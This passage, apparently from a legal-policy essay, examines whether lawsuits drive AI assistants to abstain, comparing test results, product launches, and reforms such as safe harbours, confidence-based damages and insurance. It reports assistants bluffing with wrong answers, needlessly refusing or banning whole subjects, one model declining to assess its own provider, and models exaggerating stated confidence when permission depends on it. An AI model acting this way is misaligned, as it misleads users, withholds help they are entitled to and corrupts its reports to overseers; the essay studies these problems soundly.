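Assistants seem to be attaching fewer warnings to medical answers, the opposite of what would be expected if fear of lawsuits had made vendors behave like Pennsylvania's doctors. MacCarthy quotes a study that found "fewer than 1% of outputs from models in 2025 included a warning" when they answered a medical question, and he concludes that companies are apparently abandoning such disclaimers.

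This finding is hard to reconcile with the theory that law drives vendors' behaviour, because warnings are easy to add and OpenAI's helped it win *Walters*. Vendors may think that a permanent notice below the chat box gives them the same protection. They may also have noticed that users dislike reading the same sentence after every answer. A missing warning doesn't prove that the assistant answered more questions, since a model can omit disclaimers and still withhold a drug's dose. The finding also dates from no later than August 2025, before most of the suits over ChatGPT's medical and legal advice, so it can't show how vendors reacted to them.

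Vendors' product launches since then are stronger evidence, and they suggest that lawsuits over medical advice are not the companies' main worry. In January 2026, the month Character.AI agreed to settle *Garcia*, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records and fitness devices. OpenAI had just said that about a quarter of its 800 million regular users asked about health every week. Gizmodo reports that within days OpenAI bought Torch, a start-up that gathers lab results, prescriptions and recordings of doctors' visits, and Anthropic released tools that let patients give Claude their lab results and ask it to explain them.

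These products may be consistent with a higher answer threshold. An assistant with access to a patient's test results is more likely to be right, so it can answer more questions even if the confidence required for each is higher. But a health agent developed by Google had safety gaps in 17 per cent of its summaries, although it outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks, according to a Nature study that Diaz (2026) describes in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*.

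Vendors also have growing commercial reasons to answer. *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google recently began to allow advertisements for certain pharmaceutical products in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search. In the formula for the answer threshold, advertising revenue raises b, the vendor's gain from an answer, and may also raise a, its loss from showing none, both of which lower the threshold. Advertising might also reduce w, the cost of a wrong answer, because an advertiser pays whether or not the overview is right.

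### What tests of the models show

Measuring how often an assistant answers requires putting the same questions to different models and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Launches and withdrawals are visible from outside, but they don't show this rate.

The sharpest change is between the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared. The older one, o4-mini, answered 97 per cent of the questions and GPT-5-mini only 37 per cent, and almost all of the fall was in wrong answers. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5-mini in August. It won *Walters* in May, so the answer rate fell just after a court had found its existing precautions good enough. The questions were also about facts that hardly anyone would sue over. OpenAI's researchers were arguing at the time that models should guess less, which is a simpler explanation for the fall than legal pressure.

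Even a drop this large needs careful interpretation, because answer rates depend heavily on the test. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions about obscure facts with no special instruction, it answered 97 per cent of them.

Demir's October 2026 test of legal citations provides a more recent comparison. In this test, the correct reply was sometimes that none of the options was right. Demir's published rates imply the following results per 100 passages.

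| Result | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right case | 46 | 59 |
| Correctly says that none is right | 4 | 19 |
| Picks a wrong case | 48 | 19 |
| Says that none is right when one is | 1 | 3 |

Gemini named a case for 78% of passages, compared with 94% for the older model. Almost all of its extra abstentions were correct. A higher threshold for answering can't explain this result alone, because it would also have made Gemini pick the right case less often. Gemini picked the right case more often than the older model, so it was mainly better at the task. However, the two models come from different companies, and both are inexpensive.

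Neither test covers the subjects on which vendors have the most reason to fear a lawsuit. The best evidence of withholding on those subjects is still *IatroBench*, which found that models gave patients less information than they gave doctors but couldn't establish why.

### Rival explanations

Users, competitors, journalists and researchers pressured vendors during the same years that the courts did. Each kind of pressure should have a somewhat different observable effect.

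| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Legal pressure | Fewer answers on subjects, and in places, where vendors can be sued |
| Competition for users | Fewer refusals and disclaimers everywhere |
| Tests that reward accuracy alone | More guessing on factual questions |
| Publicity | Quick changes to the exact examples in the news |
| Better models | Fewer wrong answers without many more needless refusals |

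The decline in disclaimers and the rush into health are more consistent with competition than with legal pressure. Besides their own experiment, Nahar and colleagues cite two other studies. Pasch found that users heavily penalised refusals made on ethical grounds, and participants in research by Zheng and colleagues consistently preferred a full answer to any style of refusal. A vendor can therefore gain users by removing needless refusals, whatever the courts do.

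Publicity as an explanation fits the liver searches almost perfectly and Gemma fairly well. Its effect is harder to separate from that of law than the table suggests, because lawsuits generate publicity, which brings in more claimants. As suits against it increased, OpenAI promised to relax the restrictions it had added after Adam Raine's death. A company responding mainly to its expected damages would have been less likely to make that promise then, unless its new safeguards had reduced those damages.

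The wording of a refusal also rarely shows whether legal pressure caused it. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) examines one 86-turn conversation in which a model readily analysed outside companies but repeatedly declined to assess its own provider, saying that the function was unavailable or that it lacked internal documents. Although this looks like a company protecting itself, Lee lists safety considerations and accidental effects of training alongside liability as possible causes. Lee makes no claim about which of them was at work, and a single conversation could not establish that.

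Legal pressure is the most likely cause of changes that applied only in one place or to one named person. The counselling app Ash blocked users only in Illinois after that state restricted AI therapy, and ChatGPT's trouble with Brian Hood's name began within weeks after he threatened to sue. Legal pressure probably also explains Character.AI's restriction on minors. These are all crude, excessive refusals, and they affect a small share of what people ask. For the great majority of questions, there is no good evidence that legal pressure has made assistants answer less often, and there is some evidence that they now answer health questions more often. They might have answered even more often without the threat of lawsuits, just as doctors who order more tests every year might order fewer if patients couldn't sue.

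### How to separate law from the rest

Frakes and Gruber could measure the effect of lawsuits because patients with and without the right to sue were using the same hospitals in the same years. Researchers could do something similar with assistants by asking the same product the same questions on the same day in two places with different laws. This would rule out a better model, a new benchmark or a worldwide scandal as the cause of any difference in the answers.

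The EU's new product liability directive offers a good opportunity to test this, because it applies only to newer products and covers injuries but not lost refunds. Researchers could ask assistants about drug doses and about refunds in Ireland, where the directive applies, and in Britain, where it doesn't but people also use English. They would need to record a first set of answers before vendors release products under the new rules. Suppose they found these invented answer rates.

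| Subject | Ireland, before and after | Britain, before and after | Extra change in Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 90%, then 80% | 90%, then 86% | −6 points |
| Refunds | 95%, then 94% | 95%, then 95% | −1 point |

The answer rate on drug doses fell by 10 points in Ireland. It also fell by 4 points in Britain, so that much of the Irish fall probably comes from a change that the vendor made everywhere. Another point also appears in Irish questions about refunds, to which the directive doesn't apply, so it may reflect some other European rule. The directive might explain the remaining 5 points.

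Such a study would be cheap, since a program could submit all the questions in about a day. Researchers would need roughly 2,100 independent questions for each subject, place and date, or about 17,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 5-point effect. They should also record whether each answer was right, because a lower answer rate is an improvement if only the bluffs disappear. To find needless refusals, they could put each refused question to the same model through the developer's API. If the model answers correctly there, as it could about Brian Hood, the consumer product withheld an answer it could have given.

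Search results would suit a similar test. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) uses an automated crawler to study when the overviews appear and how faithful their claims are to their sources. If somebody recorded the overviews shown in Germany and Austria for searches about companies, before and after the Munich ruling of 28 May 2026, they could check whether Google became more cautious only where German courts have jurisdiction. Searches about plants or recipes would show whether the overviews were changing for other reasons.

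All these comparisons are limited because a vendor may respond to one country's law by changing its product for everyone. The two places would then look the same even if the law had a large effect. xAI's changes to Grok in Minnesota show that vendors can vary a product by place, but adjusting a model's training for one country is much harder than switching off a feature there. Comparisons between places therefore detect blocks and bans well but could easily miss a change in the answer threshold.

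If assistants' behavior changed worldwide, researchers would have to infer the cause from when the change happened and which subjects it affected. If answers about drug doses became rarer everywhere in the weeks after a large damages award, but answers to equally difficult chemistry questions did not, legal pressure would be the most likely cause, though publicity about the award could also explain the change. Internal documents could help researchers tell which was responsible. *Starbuck v. Google* has survived the motion to dismiss, so Starbuck's lawyers can now ask Google for records of what it did after each of his complaints and why it withdrew Gemma within hours of a senator's complaint.

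## Legal designs that reward honest abstention

The blocks and bans most clearly caused by legal pressure stopped some answers but did not make the assistants better at detecting their own weak answers. A better legal design would give vendors a reason to improve that ability.

### What a reform has to achieve

The law has to make bluffing cost the vendor more than abstaining, and it has to make needless refusal costly too. Both costs must depend on facts that a court or regulator can check.

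Most existing rules don't penalize refusals. In the invented example, this leaves a fully liable vendor with an answer threshold of 0.886. If declining to answer cost the vendor 0.756 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be (4.1 − 0.756)/(0.3 + 4.1), or 0.76, which matches society's. No court can measure a vendor's costs that precisely, so lawmakers can only try to move the threshold toward society's without overshooting.

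| Design | Cost of bluffing | Cost of a needless refusal | Facts to check | How a vendor could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care standard based on measured rates | Liability if the test score is poor | Lowers the same score | Test results | Train for the test |
| Safe harbour for published rates | Loss of the safe harbour | Loss of the safe harbour | Published rates, repeat tests | Choose easy questions |
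| Duty to correct after notice | Damages for repeating a reported error | None, unless blocking is a breach | The report and later answers | Block the name or topic |
| Developer pays if the professional checked | Damages for errors that survive a check | None | Whether the professional checked | Define checking so that nobody qualifies |
| Protection for crisis responses | Loss of protection for harmful replies | Loss of protection for ending the conversation | The transcript | Adopt a protocol only on paper |
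| Limited omission liability | None of its own | Damages for withholding a specific warning | What the system retrieved | Retrieve less |
| Damages tied to stated confidence | Higher damages for confident errors | None, without a counterweight | The confidence stated | Always state low confidence |

### Measuring errors and refusals together

A court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care could look at how the vendor's assistant performs on a test that counts both wrong answers and needless refusals. Ramakrishnan's idea of comparing a developer with its most cautious competitor is similar, but it doesn't account for needless refusals.

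The scoring rule in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, which awards 1 point for each right answer and deducts 4 for each error, would suit such a test. In the 100-question example, an assistant that answers everything scores 20, one that abstains on the 20 weak questions scores 60, and one that refuses everything scores 0. If the vendor instead bans a subject that covers 20 questions, with the usual mix of strong and weak ones, the assistant scores 16.

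But this score also depends on how much the system knows. A strong model that always guesses can beat a weaker one that chooses its questions carefully. Zong and colleagues use a two-stage test to separate what a model knows from how well it chooses when to answer. The model first answers or abstains, and after each abstention the researchers make it give its best guess. The guess shows whether the abstention prevented an error or withheld a right answer. They then add the share of errors that the model avoided by abstaining to the share of right answers that it did not withhold, and subtract 1. A perfect selector scores 1, and a model that abstains at random scores about 0.

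In the 100-question example, abstaining on the weak questions catches 12 of the 16 errors and keeps 76 of the 84 right answers, for a score of 0.65. The subject ban catches a fifth of the errors and keeps four-fifths of the right answers, so it scores 0. A court could use this score to tell honest abstention from a ban, but it couldn't use the answer rate, which is 80 per cent in both cases.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* uses a measure that comes closer to detecting bluffs. It records how often a model's choice to answer or abstain is the best one given its stated confidence. A model scores badly if it answers with a stated confidence of 40 per cent when errors carry a heavy penalty. However, a model whose stated confidence is always 100 per cent can answer everything and get a perfect score, so a court would also need to know whether the stated confidence was accurate.

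Developers would train their models for any test with legal consequences, so the questions would have to be new, secret and similar to those real users ask. Somebody would also have to decide how heavily to penalise errors in each subject. A penalty of 4 points suits a confidence threshold of 0.8, which may be too low for drug doses and too high for film trivia.

### A safe harbour for verified assistants

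Lawmakers could instead protect vendors that publish their error and refusal rates and keep both within set limits. Nobody appears to have enacted exactly this, but some states are moving towards protection for AI systems that pass an independent check. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes several such schemes and recommends them. (Fathom, the non-profit that devised the model, sponsored the research.)

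On 2 June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law under which the state may license up to five private verifiers in a pilot scheme from July 2027. The state decides which harms the verifiers should guard against, the verifiers set the technical criteria, and verification carries some evidential weight in a lawsuit. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further by having courts presume that a verified vendor was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had examined. A claimant could defeat that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, material misrepresentation to the verifier, or concealment of serious risks that came to light afterwards.

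Protection this strong is risky if the conditions for keeping it are wrong. In the invented example, a vendor that pays no damages answers everything, so the conditions must deter bluffing as damages would have. Connecticut's focus on preventing harm gives verifiers no obvious reason to measure needless refusals, so a vendor might pass verification by banning difficult subjects.

Limits on both rates would prevent this. Suppose a vendor qualifies if no more than 6 per cent of its answers are wrong and it gives at least 85 per cent of the right answers it could have given. The vendor that abstains on the 20 weak questions qualifies, because 5 per cent of its answers are wrong and it gives 90 per cent of the right answers it could have given. The vendor that answers everything fails because 16 per cent of its answers are wrong. The vendor that bans a subject fails to meet either limit.

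The Ohio bill's exception for concealment also has a gap. A vendor can't conceal a risk it never discovers, so after verification it would have a reason to stop looking for risks. A duty to publish new figures every few months would remove that reason.

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns of a shortage of qualified independent auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. A test with secret questions is harder to fake than policy documents, but someone still has to write and run it.

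Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers a safe harbour for companies that meet a regulator's standards or the industry's best practice. Under the best-practice version, a start-up with a better idea could ignore the standard and rely on its insurance. The essay concedes that legal limits on liability tend to erode. It also sketches a more radical alternative in which AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk, and companies that take part are shielded from lawsuits. A hospital could use such a contract to demand a minimum answer rate as well as a maximum error rate. The contracts could also compensate outsiders, but someone the assistant defames would have had no say in the terms.

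### Correcting an answer after notice

A narrower reform would make a vendor liable if its assistant repeats a falsehood after someone has reported it with evidence. German courts have long applied a similar rule to ordinary search engines, and Volokh considers claims over such repeated falsehoods especially strong. The rule would greatly increase a vendor's liability for repeating an error without changing its liability for the first one.

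It could also apply within a conversation, because a user's objection is evidence that the answer may be wrong. Suppose an assistant is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and users object to 90 per cent of wrong answers but only 10 per cent of right ones. Once a user objects, the chance that the answer was right falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. An assistant that then repeats the answer without rechecking it, as the Hangzhou chatbot did about the university campus, is bluffing even if its first reply was reasonable. Requiring it to recheck would lose few right answers, and the transcript would show whether it had done so.

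Outside a conversation, the easiest way to comply is to block the subject, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's name. The law would have to specify that blocking a name does not count as a correction. The assistant could give the right information or say that it has no reliable information on the point, but it would have to keep answering other questions about the person.

People could abuse the rule too. A landlord who does keep tenants' deposits might report a true statement as false, and the vendor would take it down because it risks damages only by leaving it up. A vendor that checks the complaint against reliable sources and keeps the statement should therefore have a defence. The rule would still not help people who never find out what an assistant tells others about them.

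### When a professional has checked the answer

De Chiara and colleagues analyse a rule for lawyers, doctors and other experts under which the developer pays for harm unless the professional failed to check the output. The professional checks to avoid paying, and the developer improves the system because it pays for harm from errors the check misses. They find that when this rule is available, making the professional pay in every case is best mostly when her reputation has little influence on her choices.

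They acknowledge that courts need more information to apply the rule, because they have to establish whether the user checked. A legal research tool could record that a lawyer opened every case it cited, but not that she read them. Lawyers might click through the list just to create a record, and vendors might define checking so strictly in their terms that no busy lawyer could comply. A court would do better to set its own minimum, such as confirming that each case exists and supports the point.

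Checking also changes how cautious the assistant should be. Suppose checks catch 80 per cent of wrong answers before they do harm. In the invented example, the expected harm from a wrong answer then falls from 4 to 0.8, and society's threshold falls from 0.76 to 0.33, leaving aside the cost of the checks. A research tool can therefore offer a lawyer doubtful leads that an assistant for the public should withhold. A developer that paid for the errors the checks missed would still set its threshold at 0.58, because this rule doesn't make refusals more expensive.

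### Crises and withheld warnings

A narrow version of the liability shield Miers and Yeh suggest could protect a vendor if its assistant responds to suicidal thoughts with a referral and then continues the conversation. The vendor would lose the protection if the assistant encouraged self-harm, or sent a fixed message and ended the chat. Continuing the conversation would then be legally safer than ending it, the reverse of the incentive Miers and Yeh describe. Protection should depend on what the assistant wrote rather than on the company's good intentions, since any company can produce a well-meaning protocol.

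Miers and Yeh also fear that better detection of suicidal thoughts only creates evidence against the vendor. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. As CSIS explains, the system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, removes identifying details from them, and gives the people who filed them some protection from enforcement. CSIS wants a similar database for AI incidents. Vendors could use it to report crisis conversations that went badly. The protection should cover the report but not the conversation, or a vendor could shield damaging evidence by reporting it.

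Liability for withholding information would instead discourage silence by making it more expensive. It could build on section 323, but the safest form would be a narrow duty to pass on a specific warning the system had already found.

Vendors could avoid this duty by having their systems look for less information. To prevent that, a court could compare the search the system ran for the injured user with the search it normally runs for the same question. If the vendor had switched off a routine check of drug interactions, for instance, the court could treat that as carelessness.

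### Damages tied to stated confidence

An assistant can also answer and say how sure it is. Courts could encourage this by reducing damages when the assistant expressed doubt, but a simple discount works very badly.

Let p be the chance that the answer is right and s the confidence that the assistant states, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong answer costs the vendor ks², where k sets the scale, and the vendor considers only this cost. The expected cost is (1 − p)ks². Unless the answer is certain to be right, the vendor minimises this cost by setting s to 0. It would keep guessing and pay nothing by labelling every answer "0 per cent confident", a label as uninformative as a blanket warning.

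Now add a charge of k(1 − s)² for a right answer, so that the vendor also pays for being too timid. The expected cost becomes

k[p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²] = k[(s − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The vendor's choice of s affects only the term (s − p)², which is smallest when s equals p, so the vendor now minimises its expected cost by being honest. Forecasters call this penalty the Brier score. The table shows the expected cost of an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right when k is 4.

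| Stated confidence | Charge for wrong answers only | Charge for timid right answers as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Courts will not penalise a company for giving a correct answer too hesitantly, but customers might, if hedged answers are worth less to them. Suppose a vendor states an answer with confidence s, and loses m(1 − s)² in business if it is right and ks² in expected damages if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the vendor loses least by setting s to pm/(pm + (1 − p)k), which equals p only if m and k are the same. The vendor will understate its confidence if k is larger than m and overstate it if k is smaller. For example, if m is 0.3 and k is 4, a vendor whose answer is 80 per cent likely to be right will state 23 per cent. If damages are so rare that k is effectively 0.05, it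 will state 96 per cent.

A regulator could discourage understatement by auditing the labels. If answers labelled 23 per cent likely to be correct are right 80 per cent of the time, the label is as misleading as it would be with the numbers reversed. Consumer protection authorities have so far pursued companies that overstate their products' accuracy and may see little reason to pursue one that understates it.

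An assistant that reports its confidence honestly must still decide whether to answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a developer can build a threshold for answering into training by changing the reward for every answer by the same amount. Suppose s is the assistant's stated confidence and p is its chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one loses s², an honest system earns p² on average. Deducting 0.58 (about 0.76²) from every answer makes answering worthwhile only when p is at least 0.76. In law, that deduction would be a flat charge on every answer, right or wrong, so it suits developers better than legislatures. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a similar incentive doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

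Stated confidence becomes less reliable once something else depends on it. Suppose a regulator let an assistant answer medical questions only when it stated at least 76 per cent confidence. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that the approval rule that best separates good cases from bad ones also gives the system a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Under the Brier penalty with k at 4, misstating confidence by 6 points raises the expected penalty by only 0.014. If permission to answer is worth 0.04, a system that is 70 per cent sure will claim to be 76 per cent sure.

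Their solution is to raise the bar until a borderline system's penalty for exaggerating equals the value of permission. Here the bar would be 86 per cent, since the penalty for exaggerating by 10 points is 4 × 0.1², or 0.04. Systems that are between 76 and 86 per cent sure would claim 86 and pass, while less confident ones would lose more by exaggerating than they gained. The regulator would get the decisions it wanted, but a patient who read "86 per cent" might be getting an answer with only a 76 per cent chance of being right. The method fails if permission is worth more than about 0.23, because a system that is less than 76 per cent sure can then gain by claiming certainty, whatever the bar.

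### Telling a model what its answers are worth

Companies bear the legal costs and then have to change how their models behave. Changing that behavior can be hard, as I-CALM shows. I-CALM is a prompt in which Zong and colleagues combined announced payoffs with stated confidence and honesty principles.

The researchers compared I-CALM with the simple instruction to say "I don't know" and with a cut-off that withholds the answers in which the model states the least confidence. They set the cut-off to give the same answer rate as I-CALM. The table gives each method's score for selecting the right questions, on the scale from the two-stage test.

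| Model | "Say I don't know" | Confidence cut-off | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7 per cent over the cut-off. That average combines a loss of 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Llama, the oldest of the three models, so it is little help in predicting the result for a vendor using a better model.

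When the researchers stopped asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence, its answer rate fell from 56 to 25 per cent and it was worse at choosing which questions to answer. When they instead removed the payoffs from the prompt, the answer rate rose to 76 per cent and the share of answers that were wrong rose from 36 to 43 per cent. Removing the principles had a similar but smaller effect.

The most revealing test used absurd payoffs, apparently without the principles. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have raised the model's confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to above 0.99, but the share of its errors that it caught went from 48 per cent to 47. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 should have stopped it answering altogether, because even a right answer earned only 1. It caught 78 per cent of its errors but still gave 68 per cent of its right answers.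 The model seems to have treated the numbers as hints about how to behave rather than using them to work out whether to answer.

A deployer therefore can't put its expected damages in a prompt and trust the model to find the right threshold. A threshold applied by a separate program is easier to set and audit. Zong and colleagues also describe how to choose one that keeps the error rate below a target with a specified level of statistical confidence, and a safe harbour could require that kind of evidence.

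I-CALM was better than simpler versions of the same prompt at selecting which questions to answer in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three sets of questions. But all the questions had short answers that the researchers could check, unlike most requests for medical or legal advice. No vendor stood to lose customers or pay damages in the experiment, so the results can't show whether a vendor would choose to use such a prompt.

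### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers could lead vendors to consider legal costs in everyday decisions, for example by charging less to cover an assistant that abstains well. Until recently, they mostly covered AI unintentionally. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies paid for losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded those losses, which lawyers call "silent AI".

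In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. This includes bodily injury, such as harm from a wrong drug dose, and "personal and advertising injury", the part of a policy that normally covers defamation.

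Some insurers' own wording is broader. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. A company could lose cover because a claimant alleged that a chatbot was involved, even if an employee wrote the offending message.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Insurers don't necessarily use approved exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, adds that exclusions are also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Cyber insurance may not fill the gap. According to Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology*,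 it typically pays after a security incident or data breach, and a chatbot that invents a fact has caused neither.

A small specialist market has grown alongside the exclusions. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold aiSure, a policy that pays if a system misses an agreed accuracy or error target. Armilla covers hallucinations and poor performance up to $25 million, but it probably won't pay for a single bad answer. According to The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong*, the insurer must agree that performance has fallen below initial expectations, for example because the error rate has risen from 5 to 15 per cent.

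Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, comes closer to covering a loss like Jake Moffatt's. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the policy covers financial losses that other people suffer through AI errors and misstatements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million in coverage, but customers must first pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside evaluations every quarter.

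Other insurers keep AI in their ordinary policies but cap what they will pay. The Stack gives the example of a $5 million errors-and-omissions policy that pays at most $25,000 for AI problems. That might still be useful to an airline that makes many small mistakes about refunds, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a serious injury.

### Whether premiums can reward abstention

Insurance changes the vendor's threshold for answering by changing how much the vendor pays for a wrong answer. If the premium does not depend on how often the assistant is wrong, the fully liable vendor in the invented example behaves as if it paid no damages and answers everything. If the vendor must pay a tenth of each loss itself, the threshold is 0.375. If the premium rises by exactly the expected harm from each answer, the threshold returns to its uninsured level of 0.886. Even a perfectly priced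 premium therefore leaves the vendor refusing too much, because insurers charge for expected errors but do not compensate for the benefit users lose when the assistant withholds a useful answer.

Insurance like Armilla's could expose bluffing, but it could also reward it. In the 100-question example, an assistant's error rate would rise from 5 to 16 per cent if it stopped abstaining on its weak questions, so an insurer that monitored error rates would notice. But if the policy pays when performance deteriorates, a vendor could be rewarded for lowering its threshold for answering to please users. To prevent this, the insurer would have to fix the threshold in the contract. It would also have to track the answer rate, or the vendor could hold its error rate down by barring the assistant from some subjects.

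In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will manage this, because insurers failed at something similar with cybersecurity. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data. They assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often saved nothing on premiums. Insurers that asked for closer inspections risked losing customers to competitors that didn't.

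Chatbot errors have the same problems. Vendors seldom have to report them, and last year's claims may reveal little about this year's model. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to concentrate on reducing their customers' legal exposure, perhaps by bringing in lawyers or requiring symbolic safeguards. A prominent warning would be a natural choice, since OpenAI's warnings helped it so much in *Walters*.

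Existing claims data are a poor guide for a company such as an airline. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI barely appear. The sums also vary enormously. CSIS cites both Air Canada's $812 and a $110 million defamation claim against Google, though the Google figure is only the amount sought.

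CSIS, like Schwarcz and Wolff, wants regulators to collect reports of AI incidents. That would help insurers price errors, but a needless refusal rarely looks like an incident, because the person who didn't get an answer usually doesn't know that the assistant could have given one. To reward good abstention, an insurer would have to run something like the two-stage test itself and base part of the premium on the result.

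According to CSIS, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about uninsurable AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right that companies will be able to buy cover, but it could still cost the same whether the assistant guesses or abstains.

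Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, which limits how much cover they will sell. This limit matters most for developers, because only they can change how a model is trained. A cheaper policy could persuade an airline to choose better documents or a more sensible cut-off, but to influence training, insurers would have to cover a large part of the developers' risk. OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks was reportedly no more than $300 million in October 2025.
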